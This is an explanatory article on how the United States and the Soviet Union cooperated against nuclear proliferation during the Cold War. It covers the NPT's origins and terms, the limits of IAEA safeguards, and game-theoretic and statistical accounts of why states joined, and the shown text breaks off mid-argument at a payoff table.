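# United States–Soviet cooperation against nuclear proliferation during the Cold War

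## How nuclear weapons spread and what the two superpowers did about it

From the early 1960s until the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons, while they kept and enlarged their own arsenals. They jointly sponsored the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and under which most of the world's states have given up the right to build such weapons. They also helped found a group of exporting countries that sets conditions on sales of nuclear equipment. In 1977 a Soviet warning led the United States and its allies to press South Africa not to use a test site in the Kalahari Desert. Proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not have them, and the nonproliferation regime is the combination of treaty, inspections, export rules and informal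 pressure that limits this spread.

American officials expected the number of nuclear powers to grow quickly. Robert McNamara, defence secretary in the 1960s, estimated that West Germany and up to seven other countries, including China, India, Israel, Japan and Sweden, could soon build the bomb (Cameron 2020, *What History Can Teach*). Several of these countries were rich, technically able and on good terms with Washington.

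### Two routes to bomb material

The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is the material at its core, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009). When a neutron hits an atom of this material, the atom must split and release more neutrons, so that the reaction sustains itself. The two materials that matter in practice are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The numbers denote isotopes, varieties of an element that differ only in how many neutrons they contain.

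Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is useless as the core of a bomb. Enrichment, the industrial process that raises the share of uranium-235, is difficult because the two isotopes behave almost identically. A typical power reactor uses uranium enriched to 3.5 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to 90 percent or more.

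Reactor fuel is closer to bomb material than those figures suggest. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4 percent uranium-235, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other 993 atoms. To reach 20 percent it removes another 140, and to go from there to 90 percent it removes only 27 more. Real plants also lose some uranium-235 along the way. This is roughly why the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine tenths of the effort needed to make weapons-grade material. It also means that an operator can reconfigure a commercial fuel plant to make bomb material.

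The plutonium route starts in a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, whether or not the operator wants it. Reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium from the used fuel. This is easier in principle than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but used fuel is so radioactive that operators must work behind heavy shielding with remote-handling equipment.

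According to *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards*, a 1977 study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, a 1,000-megawatt civilian power station produces about 250 kilograms of plutonium-239 a year, and a bomb takes 5 to 10 kilograms. That is enough for 25 to 50 bombs a year. Plutonium from power reactors is less suitable for weapons because it contains a higher proportion of an isotope that can set the bomb off too early. But the Union of Concerned Scientists estimated that even a bomb that misfired this way could explode with the force of about 1,000 tons of TNT.

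A country that bought a reactor to generate electricity ended up with plutonium in its used fuel and lacked only a reprocessing plant to extract it. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, cites a study in which Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American nuclear research centre, concluded that a small, crude plant could be running four to six months after construction began and could produce the first 10 kilograms of plutonium metal about a week later. Exporters therefore had a good deal of power over who could build a bomb. They could refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants, demand the used fuel back, or insist on inspections.

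### What inspectors could detect

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957 both to promote nuclear energy and to control it, carries out the inspections. Under its safeguards, a state keeps records of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they count and measure on site. They also seal containers, install cameras and send samples to laboratories. These measures don't physically prevent a government from taking the material. Inspectors can only report what they find, and the risk of early detection is supposed to deter governments from trying.

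In the 1960s the IAEA inspected mainly what a foreign supplier had provided, such as a particular reactor, its fuel and the plutonium that formed in it. The customer could legally run other plants that no inspector saw. This became a serious gap by the middle of the decade because industrial countries without nuclear weapons were developing plants that did not depend wholly on imports, as the IAEA's bulletin later explained. The NPT required its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, known as full-scope safeguards. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, describe these as a major change from the earlier rules, and it took a committee of nearly 50 countries 82 meetings to work out the model agreement. States outside the treaty could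 continue under the old rules. The exporters' group did not make full-scope safeguards a condition of sale until 1992, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

The IAEA's numerical targets for its inspectors go back to recommendations by an expert panel in 1977. The agency treats the quantities below as possibly enough for one bomb. The conversion times assume that a state has everything else ready and needs only to turn the material into metal parts.

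| Material | Quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Target for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20 percent or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (reactor fuel) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The top two rows show that a state could finish the parts weeks before the target date for detecting the theft. Cochran finds this puzzling, and adds that even prompt detection would leave too little time for diplomatic pressure to work. Cochran also argues that the quantities are about eight times too high, since a skilled designer needs much less.

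Reprocessing plants pose a different problem, because their plutonium is in solutions and powders that inspectors cannot count like fuel rods. According to Cochran, the amount of plutonium measured at such a plant differs from the amount recorded by 0.5 to 1 percent of throughput. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of used fuel a year, about 1 percent of it plutonium, processes 800 kilograms of plutonium and leaves 4 to 8 kilograms unaccounted for. That is up to one bomb's worth a year, and a commercial plant may be ten times larger. Carlson and colleagues, who spent their careers in and around the safeguards system and judge it much more favorably, accept that accounting alone cannot detect the loss of one bomb's worth a year at the largest plants.

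The most serious weakness of safeguards was that they could miss secret plants. Iraq joined the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards, yet inspectors learned of its weapons programme only in 1991, after the Gulf War. They had been checking the plants that Iraq declared, and had no procedures for finding a programme with no obvious link to those plants. Cold War safeguards worked reasonably well at known reactors and less well at reprocessing plants, but detected almost nothing that was undeclared. Governments that wanted to stop proliferation had to rely on export controls and their own intelligence services to cover what safeguards missed.

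### The treaty and the main dates

The NPT divides states by a date. Under Article IX, a nuclear-weapon state is one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other country is a non-nuclear-weapon state and can join only on those terms, whatever it has built since. The first six articles, in the text that the UN's disarmament office provides in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, come down to this:

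- Article I: nuclear-weapon states promise not to give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and not to help non-nuclear-weapon states to get them.
- Article II: non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives.
- Article III: non-nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and all members promise to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to such states only under safeguards.
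- Article IV: all members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and promise to help one another to develop it.
- Article V: non-nuclear-weapon states may share cheaply in any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers then hoped to use for digging canals and reservoirs.
- Article VI: all members promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

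The obligations are unequal. Article III requires no inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states, although all five later volunteered some civilian plants for inspection, partly to answer the complaint that inspections put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The treaty also doesn't forbid the five to build more weapons while the negotiations under Article VI continue. Despite this exemption, France and China joined only in 1992, as Bowdoin College's *Echoes of the Steppe* notes.

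The events that matter most for what follows are these:

- 1945: the United States tests the first nuclear weapon and drops two on Japan.
- 1949: the Soviet Union carries out its first test.
- 1952: Britain carries out its first test.
- 1960: France carries out its first test.
- 1964: China carries out its first test.
- 1 July 1968: the NPT opens for signature in London, Moscow and Washington.
- 5 March 1970: the NPT enters into force, after 43 states have ratified it.
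- 1974: India, which has not signed, explodes what it calls a peaceful nuclear device.
- November 1975: the main nuclear exporters meet in London, and in 1977 they agree on common guidelines.
- August 1977: Moscow alerts Washington to South Africa's test site in the Kalahari.
- 1989–1991: the Cold War ends and the Soviet Union breaks up.

### Enemies in the same years

This cooperation is surprising given the wider relationship between the two powers. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev issued ultimatums in 1958 and 1961 demanding that Western forces leave West Berlin. In October 1962 the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the two countries to the edge of nuclear war. The State Department's chronology of the decade, *Milestones in the History of U.S. Foreign Relations*, also includes the Vietnam War, in which Moscow armed the side that American troops were fighting, and the Soviet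 invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, seven weeks after the two governments signed the NPT.

A 1972 agreement froze the number of US and Soviet long-range missile launchers, but the arms race continued in weapons technology through the 1970s and 1980s. When Moscow passed on its warning about the Kalahari in 1977, the two powers were at odds over the civil war in Angola, where Cuban and Soviet forces faced South African forces.

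The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against proliferation through most of this period. *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, by William Potter and Sarah Bidgood in War on the Rocks, describes American and Soviet officials who shared sensitive intelligence, worked out export rules and met regularly to discuss cases that worried either side. Potter and Bidgood wrote it in 2018 to urge Washington and Moscow to resume this cooperation, and most of their examples are successes. Still, they draw on declassified cables and records of conversations, in which senior officials on both sides treated each other as real partners.

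### Three explanations and where they part

One explanation for why two such enemies cooperated on this is that most other states wanted them to. A country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours have none either, and on this view the NPT was a bargain in which many states gave up an option that few of them meant to use. The UN General Assembly unanimously backed an Irish resolution against the further spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, and it endorsed the NPT on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the American Society of International Law's reprint of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). The 1968 vote is weaker evidence than the margin suggests, because France, India, Brazil and Argentina abstained, according to the IAEA's record, and South Africa voted in favour but stayed out of the treaty until 1991.

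A second answer is collusion, used here neutrally to mean coordination between rivals to restrict others. Nuclear weapons would have let smaller states resist pressure from either superpower, and could have drawn both superpowers into other countries' wars. Cameron argues that the arms control agreements of the 1960s and early 1970s served the superpowers' shared interest in keeping the world dominated by two powers, and notes that governments in both halves of Europe suspected this at the time.

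The remaining explanation assumes much less cooperation between the superpowers. Each had allies and client states that depended on it for protection, arms or technology, and each had its own reasons to keep them from acquiring a bomb. The United States stationed a large force in West Germany and would have put that protection in doubt if the West Germans had moved towards nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set conditions on the nuclear fuel it sold. If each superpower mainly policed its own bloc, the Non-Proliferation Treaty may have done little more than formalize what both were already doing.

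These accounts overlap, and much of the evidence fits all of them, but they differ on six questions. One is why the two governments agreed when they did. Other states were asking for a treaty, China's bomb and the prospect of a German one alarmed both governments, and each may have agreed only once it had its allies under control. A second question is whether they restrained their own clients. If they did not, the policing account fails, but the collusion account could still hold, because colluding powers might well have made exceptions for useful allies. A third is whether they could control other exporters, since France and West Germany had reactors and fuel plants to sell and commercial reasons to sell them.

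The Kalahari episode bears on whether the two superpowers would make sacrifices to act together, which separate policing would never have required. The exemption made the terms unequal. Unequal terms can last as long as the weaker parties think the bargain worth having, but if the two powers imposed them, they should last only as long as those powers can enforce them. American intelligence had warned that as many as 15 countries had incentives to go nuclear, and the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) counts only five more that have built the bomb since the treaty. It leaves open how much credit the treaty deserves, and some of the 15 might never have gone ahead even without it.

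## The case that the treaty was a bargain most states wanted

On the bargain view, most governments feared being the only country without nuclear weapons in a region where others were acquiring them, and no government could prevent that on its own. The NPT let each government forgo the bomb on the assurance that the others would do the same.

Diplomats and arms-control specialists usually describe the treaty instead as a "grand bargain" in which countries without the bomb renounced it in return for civilian technology and progress towards disarmament. Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), in *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, doubt that the superpowers took their side of this exchange very seriously. But a country could gain from its neighbours' promises not to build the bomb even if Washington and Moscow never meant to keep their own promises.

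### Two neighbours and a bomb

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, describes the problem as an arms race between two neighbours. Building a bomb costs each of them c. A country that alone has the bomb gains influence worth z over its rival, and the rival loses the same amount. If both build it, neither gains any influence and both have paid the cost. With z at 5 and c at 2 (numbers chosen only for illustration), one country's results look like this:

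| | Neighbour refrains | Neighbour arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Country refrains** | 0 | −5 |
| **Country arms** | 3 | −2 |

Whatever the neighbour does, arming leaves the country 3 points better off. So both arm and end up at −2, when they could both have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises only if z is larger than c. Where the rivalry is mild, with z at 1 for example, a bomb that costs 2 is a waste of money whatever the neighbour does, and the government loses nothing by signing a treaty to give it up.

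Promises alone do not get the two neighbours out of the dilemma, because a government that believes its neighbour's promise gains 3 by breaking its own. But its lead lasts only until the neighbour builds a bomb too. Suppose that takes one round, and the same scores repeat every few years. The country that armed first then scores 3 once and −2 in every later round, so after three rounds its total is −1 and it would have done better not to arm. Inspections help because early warning shortens the lead.

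Many governments may not have been in a prisoner's dilemma. Kaplow (2014), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, argues that each government keeps to an agreement as long as it expects enough others to do the same. When the UN Secretary-General asked governments in 1962 on what conditions they would give up the right to nuclear weapons, most of the 62 that replied said they would do so only if their neighbours did too. A government that means this doesn't want to exploit an unarmed neighbour and mostly needs reassurance. But a government that secretly wanted the bomb could have given the same reply, since answering a questionnaire commits a government to nothing.

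Thresholds also make the arrangement fragile. If one country arms, it can push a nervous neighbour past its threshold, and that neighbour can then push the next.

### Ireland, Latin America and Sweden

Ireland, a small country outside both alliances, brought its first proposals to the United Nations in 1958, and the General Assembly adopted an early version of the Irish resolution the following year. The 1961 version called for an agreement under which nuclear states would keep control of their weapons and not share the information needed to make them, and all other states would promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker 1980), a history by a member of Egypt's delegation to the negotiations, calls this the treaty's guiding concept. Articles I and II of the NPT follow it closely.

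In 1965 the General Assembly added five principles for the negotiators. The treaty should have no loopholes, strike an acceptable balance between the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear states, be a step towards disarmament, contain workable provisions to make it effective, and leave groups of countries free to ban nuclear weapons from their own regions. The non-aligned members of the UN's disarmament committee in Geneva, which belonged to neither bloc, had proposed these principles. According to Shaker, the two resolutions dominated the negotiations until the text was finished.

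The demand for a treaty was real and came early, but it did not produce one by itself. The United States presented its first draft in August 1965 and the Soviet Union followed in September, seven years after Ireland's first proposals. According to Gibbons (2021), the superpowers took longer to make their own strategic calculation about the risks of widespread proliferation. The bargain view explains why so many states accepted a treaty better than it explains why the two governments started drafting one when they did.

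Latin American governments went ahead without waiting for them and in 1967 concluded the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which keeps nuclear weapons out of the region. The Wilson Center's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968* recounts that the Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles argued the treaty would spare these governments the expense of nuclear arms races, which is almost exactly the two-neighbour argument.

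Sweden is a harder test, because it had a weapons programme to give up. In 1963 Prime Minister Tage Erlander told the United States that Sweden could develop its own weapons quickly and easily. He said there was no desire to do so, but that the decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. He hoped that an agreement among the great powers would "spare the Government from facing this issue." Verdier, who recounts the exchange, counts Sweden among the countries for which the treaty's terms were enough, and dates the end of its programme to 1972. Sweden belonged to no alliance, so neither superpower could make it comply by threatening to withdraw troops or a formal guarantee.

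Erlander's remark fits the bargain view well but also complicates it. Sweden could not keep West Germany from getting the bomb. The assurance he wanted could come only from governments with power over Bonn, so he looked to the great powers. A voluntary bargain among smaller states may have needed the superpowers to guarantee it from the start.

### What smaller states got into the text

Washington and Moscow wrote the drafts, but they needed other countries to sign. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) uses declassified American records to trace what happened after the two governments presented identical texts in August 1967. Those texts already included an article on peaceful nuclear energy, which the Americans had wanted to hold back as a later concession until Soviet negotiators persuaded them to include it at once. In the note it sent out with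 the draft, Washington attributed the article to suggestions from non-nuclear countries.

Mexico's ambassador to the Geneva talks, Jorge Castañeda, presented his government's amendments the next month. He called the draft satisfactory on the whole and had no quarrel with the ban itself. His amendments dealt with what countries would get in return for accepting it. One of them led to Article VI, on disarmament. The others, along with requests from elsewhere, fared as follows:

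| Request | Who pressed for it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A "duty" of nuclear states to promote peaceful nuclear energy in other countries | Mexico | Both superpowers refused the word "duty" but accepted Nigeria's proposal that they "facilitate" it (Article IV) |
| Access to peaceful nuclear explosions | Mexico | Article V, which has had almost no practical effect |
| The right to form regional nuclear-weapon-free zones | Mexico | Article VII, a basis for later zones in Africa and the South Pacific |
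| Regular conferences to review the treaty | Japan, Italy, Sweden, Romania | A conference after five years, and more at five-year intervals if a majority asks (Article VIII) |

Mexico asked that help with peaceful nuclear explosions be provided without discrimination, at the lowest possible charge, and through international bodies in which non-nuclear states had adequate representation, according to a telegram reproduced in the National Security Archive's *The Mexican Amendments*. Pressure for a fairer text came from inside both blocs as well as from non-aligned states. Of the countries in the last row of the table, Japan and Italy were American allies and Romania was a Soviet ally.

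Smaller states also got a time limit. The United States had wanted a treaty of unlimited duration, according to Michal Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, but the final text instead required a decision on extension after 25 years. Kaplow attributes the limit partly to non-nuclear states' worry that the nuclear powers would have little reason to disarm once everyone else had signed for good. The gain was modest, since Onderco cites a count in which about half of all international security treaties have a time limit and the average term is five years. When the 25 years ran out in 1995, the members extended the treaty indefinitely, which the American Academy of Arts & Sciences takes as a clear sign of how much they valued it. But the United States had campaigned hard for the extension, so the decision was not wholly spontaneous.

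The superpowers probably conceded little on peaceful energy. The historian Dane Swango, whose work Gheorghe reviews in the forum with Gavin, finds that Article IV changed little in American practice. Washington went on deciding whom to help according to its wider interests, as it had before the treaty. Burr adds that the United States was meanwhile working with European allies to restrict exports of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Neither superpower won votes by giving up anything it badly wanted. This considerably weakens the case for a "grand bargain" between nuclear and non-nuclear states, but it doesn't affect the case that the treaty was an exchange of promises among neighbours.

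### Historians and political scientists on the smaller states

Older histories of the treaty relied heavily on the recollections of former officials who had negotiated it. Popp, Horovitz and Wenger (2017), in *Negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, shift attention to the countries the treaty was meant to bind, with chapters on Mexico, India, Japan, Australia, Italy and the Netherlands, among others. The volume endorses the bargain view only with qualifications. Its introduction calls the regime "discriminatory", and the title of Popp's chapter describes a shift "From Superpower Collusion to Global Compromise". That description seems fair, since the smaller states entered late and changed the terms of something the superpowers had begun.

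Jonathan Hunt's dissertation *Into the bargain* puts less weight on any single cause. It treats the treaty as something that might not have happened, shaped by alliances, domestic politics, decolonization and the Vietnam War. In Hunt's account, the parties did share a feeling that the nuclear age needed some order before the next crisis got out of hand.

Kaplow (2022), in *Membership*, a chapter of *Signing Away the Bomb*, makes the most direct case that smaller states joined by their own choice. Kaplow argues that governments joined when the regime looked likely to work, because only then could they expect others to keep their promises. American pressure, which scholars often cite as the reason countries joined, does not in Kaplow's view account well for how membership changed over time. The chapter draws on statistics and on archives from Australia and Switzerland. If Kaplow is right, strict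 inspections can attract members, although scholars of international organizations usually assume that demanding treaties have fewer.

### The countries a voluntary bargain could not hold

A voluntary treaty will attract the countries that give up least by joining. Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco ratified quickly, and Verdier thinks some countries of this kind would have renounced the bomb for much less than the treaty offered. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and Argentina and Brazil stayed out until the 1990s, even though India and Brazil were among the non-aligned states that proposed the five principles of 1965. Political scientists distinguish agreements that constrain their members from those that merely screen for countries that would have behaved well anyway, and on this objection the NPT mostly did the second.

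The two-neighbour game strengthens the objection. If z rises from 5 to 20, to represent a country with a very dangerous rival, arming first brings 18 points, and the rival's answering bomb takes nine more rounds to wipe out that gain. Such a country has little reason to be patient, and even less if its rival makes no promise. India's rival China already had the bomb and could keep it under the treaty, which therefore offered India no exchange of promises among neighbours. American documents published by the National Security Archive described India's position as "China at her back, and Pakistan lurking on the sidelines." After India exploded a nuclear device, Pakistan had much the same reason to refuse the treaty.

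Joining the treaty did not always stop a state from pursuing nuclear weapons. Kaplow counts 16 countries, excluding the five recognized nuclear powers, that have had active weapons programmes since 1968. Nine of them belonged to the treaty at some point while the programme was running.

Defenders of the bargain reply that it failed to restrain only a few countries. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that dozens of countries now have the money, scientists and technology to build a bomb, but only a handful have done so. According to the American Academy, the great majority of countries that began weapons research dropped it before they had a weapon. Only one treaty member, North Korea, went on to build one, and it left the treaty first.

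A few states' decisions also mattered because they could lead others to seek the bomb. The bargain could work without stopping India, as long as it kept India's bomb from prompting other states to build their own. Japanese officials, for example, had warned American representatives that nuclear tests by India or others might lead Japan to seek a bomb. Japan still ratified the NPT in 1976, two years after India's explosion.

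The Japanese case supports the reply only in part. In Kaplow's account, Tokyo concluded that its interests lay in staying under American nuclear protection, and in 1974 Japanese defence officials argued that the ability to build a bomb would get them a stronger American guarantee. West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan were also considering or pursuing nuclear weapons in the treaty's early years, and they too relied on the United States for their security. The exchange of promises explains the Swedish and Mexican cases well, but for the allies that could most easily have built a bomb there is a simpler possible explanation: the United States protected them and did not want them to build one.

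## The case that the superpowers colluded

China and France stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, and in the 1960s both objected to what diplomats called a condominium, the joint rule of two powers over everyone else. Their complaint predated the treaty. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in July 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, the Chinese government called the agreement a fraud that would preserve the three countries' nuclear monopoly. President Charles de Gaulle of France refused to sign it, and in a broadcast in April 1965 he criticized the division of the world between two hegemonies, a division he dated to the Yalta conference of 1945. Critics elsewhere later spoke of "nuclear apartheid".

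China and France both had an interest in alleging collusion, because each needed an argument for continuing its nuclear program. China was fifteen months from its first nuclear test when it denounced the test ban, and France was building its own arsenal. China also accused Washington of bad faith. Gavin and colleagues cite a Romanian record from September 1975 in which the Chinese vice-premier, Ji Dengkui, said that the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, regarded treaties as pieces of paper that could be torn up at any time. This accusation is hard to reconcile with the charge of collusion, since two governments that thought treaties worthless had little reason to draft one together.

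Historians who have since used the archives accept much of the charge. Gavin writes that the two governments colluded because each had a national interest in keeping the bomb from friends and enemies alike, and Roland Popp calls their dealings an "unholy co-operation". This leaves open how two states could restrain more than a hundred others, and what they had to give up to do it. Political scientists have offered two theories. One holds that the nuclear powers secured restraint by giving other states something in return, and the other explains why neither superpower could have managed alone.

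### Restraint as something to buy

Verdier starts from the arms race between two neighbours, in which a bomb costs c and brings influence worth z over an unarmed rival, and adds a buyer. Verdier treats the nuclear powers as a single player that wants everyone else to stay unarmed. A state that gives up the bomb forgoes z and saves c, so restraint costs it z − c. The nuclear powers can pay a reward, a, to states that join the treaty and inflict a penalty, d, on states that stay out. A state joins if

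a + d ≥ z − c

The condition is the same whatever the neighbour does. If the neighbour stays unarmed, z is the influence the state could gain by arming, and if the neighbour arms, z is the influence the state loses by failing to match it.

Take three states that would each pay 4 for a bomb and that face no penalty for staying out. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Strength of rivalry (z) | Cost of restraint (z − 4) | Reward in a separate deal | Reward in a uniform treaty |
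|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | | **11** | **24** |

A treaty offers every state the same terms. To win over the third state, the nuclear powers must therefore give all three as much as the third requires, and 13 of the 24 points go to states that would have joined for less.

Separate deals add costs because diplomats have to negotiate each one from scratch. If each treaty or side deal costs 5 to negotiate, three separate deals cost 26 in total and one generous treaty costs 29. The cheapest way to get all three states is a modest treaty that pays the first two states 3 each, plus a side deal that pays the third state 8, for a total of 24. But if each unarmed state is worth only 10 to the nuclear powers, they do better to leave the third state out, because its side deal costs 13.

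Verdier's three tools follow from this reasoning. The treaty brings in states with mild rivalries. Side deals, mostly promises of military protection, bring in states with more serious ones. South Korea's side deal also included a threat. When it planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France, Washington threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep American troops in the country. States that demand too much in return for joining, such as India, stay outside and face punishment, chiefly the loss of access to nuclear material and technology.

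In Verdier's model, the nuclear powers also have a reason to keep their own weapons. A promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons carries little weight if the country making it is getting rid of them. India wanted the superpowers to disarm, but in Verdier's view they could not have done so without weakening the promises that kept other states in the treaty. Fair or not, this is a real constraint, at least for a system that relies so heavily on guarantees.

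Jane Vaynman, a political scientist who reviews the newer historical work in the forum with Gavin, doubts that the treaty offered much of a reward for joining. Countries could get help with civilian nuclear energy without joining, so that help adds nothing to a, the reward for membership. In the example above, a treaty with no reward attracts only the first state, which would have stayed unarmed anyway. The help was also worth most to countries without nuclear technology, which were not the ones that worried Washington. Vaynman's objection doesn't rule out the side deals, but it means they must have provided nearly all the incentive to join.

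### The price of cheating

A state can also join, collect its reward and build a bomb in secret. Let q be the chance that inspectors miss the programme and s the penalty if they find it. Verdier assumes that a cheat who is caught loses the reward as well, so a member stays honest if

a + s ≥ (z − c) ÷ (1 − q)

For the third state in the example, z − c is 8. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the reward and penalty must total at least 16, so a reward of 8 requires a penalty of at least 8. If they catch one cheat in ten, the total must be at least 80, and the same reward requires a penalty of at least 72. Cold War inspectors rarely found undeclared plants, so one in ten is probably closer to the actual detection rate for a government prepared to build one. The formal penalty was referral to the UN Security Council, where either superpower could veto any action, so punishing a cheat through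 the Council required both to agree.

Harsher treatment of outsiders makes this problem worse. If the penalty for staying out rises from 0 to 3, the third state will join for a reward of 5 instead of 8. But it then has less to lose if inspectors catch it cheating, so the penalty for cheating has to rise from 8 to 11, even if inspectors catch half of all cheats. Verdier argues that threats against outsiders bring in states that would rather stay out, and that these states are the hardest to keep from cheating.

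In Verdier's model, a nuclear power loses something just by making a threat. Without that assumption, the nuclear powers could threaten every holdout with ruin, never have to carry out the threat, and secure universal restraint at no loss to themselves. The assumption is reasonable but ad hoc, because Verdier does not model how the nuclear powers make their threats credible.

### What the membership records show

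Verdier tested the theory on the dates when countries ratified the NPT. The widest version covers 157 countries, 151 of which ratified, and leaves out the five recognized nuclear powers. The test estimates how much a given characteristic raises or lowers the rate at which countries still outside the treaty ratify it.

| Characteristic | Change in the rate of ratification |
|---|---|
| Long-running military rivalry with another state | −41% |
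| Formal defence guarantee from either superpower | +71% |
| Membership of the Rio Pact | −57% |
| Income per head one standard deviation above average | −35% |
| Population one standard deviation above average | −23% |
| American aid per head one standard deviation above average | +4% |
| The years 1991–2002 | +131% |

Most of this fits the model. Countries with a dangerous rival were slower to join, as were large and rich ones that could more easily afford a bomb, while countries with a superpower's protection joined sooner.

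The Latin American members of the Rio Pact, a 1947 defence treaty with the United States, had an American guarantee and should have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty early. They joined late, even though the United States had been dominant in their region longer than anywhere else. Neither rivalry nor protection has a statistically significant effect in Verdier's first version of the test, which does not separate these countries from others. Both effects appear once the test treats them as a special case. Multiplying the two figures in the table gives the Rio Pact countries a ratification rate about a quarter lower than that of a country with no guarantee. Verdier has no ready explanation beyond the region's love-hate relationship with Washington. The Treaty of Tlatelolco may be part of the answer, since it gave Latin American governments a regional ban on nuclear weapons that they had written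 themselves.

Two further results bear on the view that the treaty was a voluntary bargain. Countries were somewhat more likely to ratify once their neighbours had, though the statistical support for this is weak, and the total number of members made no noticeable difference. If governments were waiting for others to join first, they seem to have paid more attention to their neighbours than to total membership.

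Ratifications also ran at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991. Verdier attributes this to weak inspections and to the exporters' group not meeting for thirteen years, which left the nuclear powers less able to punish countries outside the treaty or monitor those inside it. This explanation is plausible but hard to establish, because a single variable covering all fifteen years also captures the effects of anything else that changed in that period. For example, the countries keenest to join may already have done so.

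None of these figures can show that the superpowers colluded. Verdier counts American and Soviet guarantees together, and a guarantee would speed up ratification just as much if each superpower dealt with its own allies without consulting the other. The model can't show collusion either, because it assumes from the start that the nuclear powers act as one. It leaves out how two governments that had nearly gone to war over Cuba came to cooperate, which is what most needs explaining.

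### Why neither superpower could do it alone

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, use game theory to model the United States and the Soviet Union as separate players. As quoted by Maddux and Macdonald (2017) in *Article Review Forum 68*, they chose "collusion" over "cooperation" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private and sometimes disguised it, and because it "came at the expense of certain states".

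Their theory combines the two usual accounts of the treaty, as a bargain and as a cartel. Most governments prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many, and they will forgo the bomb if they expect others to do the same. A few want it whatever others do. Persuasion will not stop these few, so someone has to coerce them, and Coe and Vaynman assume that only the superpowers can.

The first reason the superpowers need each other is that coercion takes a lot of resources. Suppose each would spend up to 30 units to keep the number of nuclear powers small, and stopping one determined state takes 10 (again, these numbers are only illustrative). Stopping four takes 40, which neither superpower would spend alone, but each would spend 20 if they split it evenly. Stopping twenty would take 100 from each, and the arrangement would collapse. The superpowers can coerce a few determined states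 only because most other states comply willingly.

The willing states in turn depend on the coercion. A government that gives up the bomb expecting its neighbours to do the same needs to know that somebody will stop a neighbour that doesn't. The Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, wanted more or less this when he hoped the great powers would settle the German question for him. Coe and Vaynman improve on both older accounts here. The bargain view doesn't easily explain who reassured countries like Sweden, and it is hard to see how two powers would have had the resources to coerce everyone, as the cartel view requires.

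The superpowers could not dictate any terms they liked. According to *A subtle call to greatness*, an article on the treaty's extension, even together they lacked the diplomatic power to make the NPT permanent during the Cold War. The United States achieved this only in 1995, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

The second reason is that each superpower could take advantage of the other's restraint. A superpower that lets its friends have the bomb strengthens its own side against the rival. It also loses influence over those friends, who no longer need its protection so badly. Put the gain at 3 and the loss at 2, and Washington's results look like this:

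| | Moscow restrains its friends | Moscow lets its friends arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington restrains its friends** | 0 | −3 |
| **Washington lets its friends arm** | 1 | −2 |

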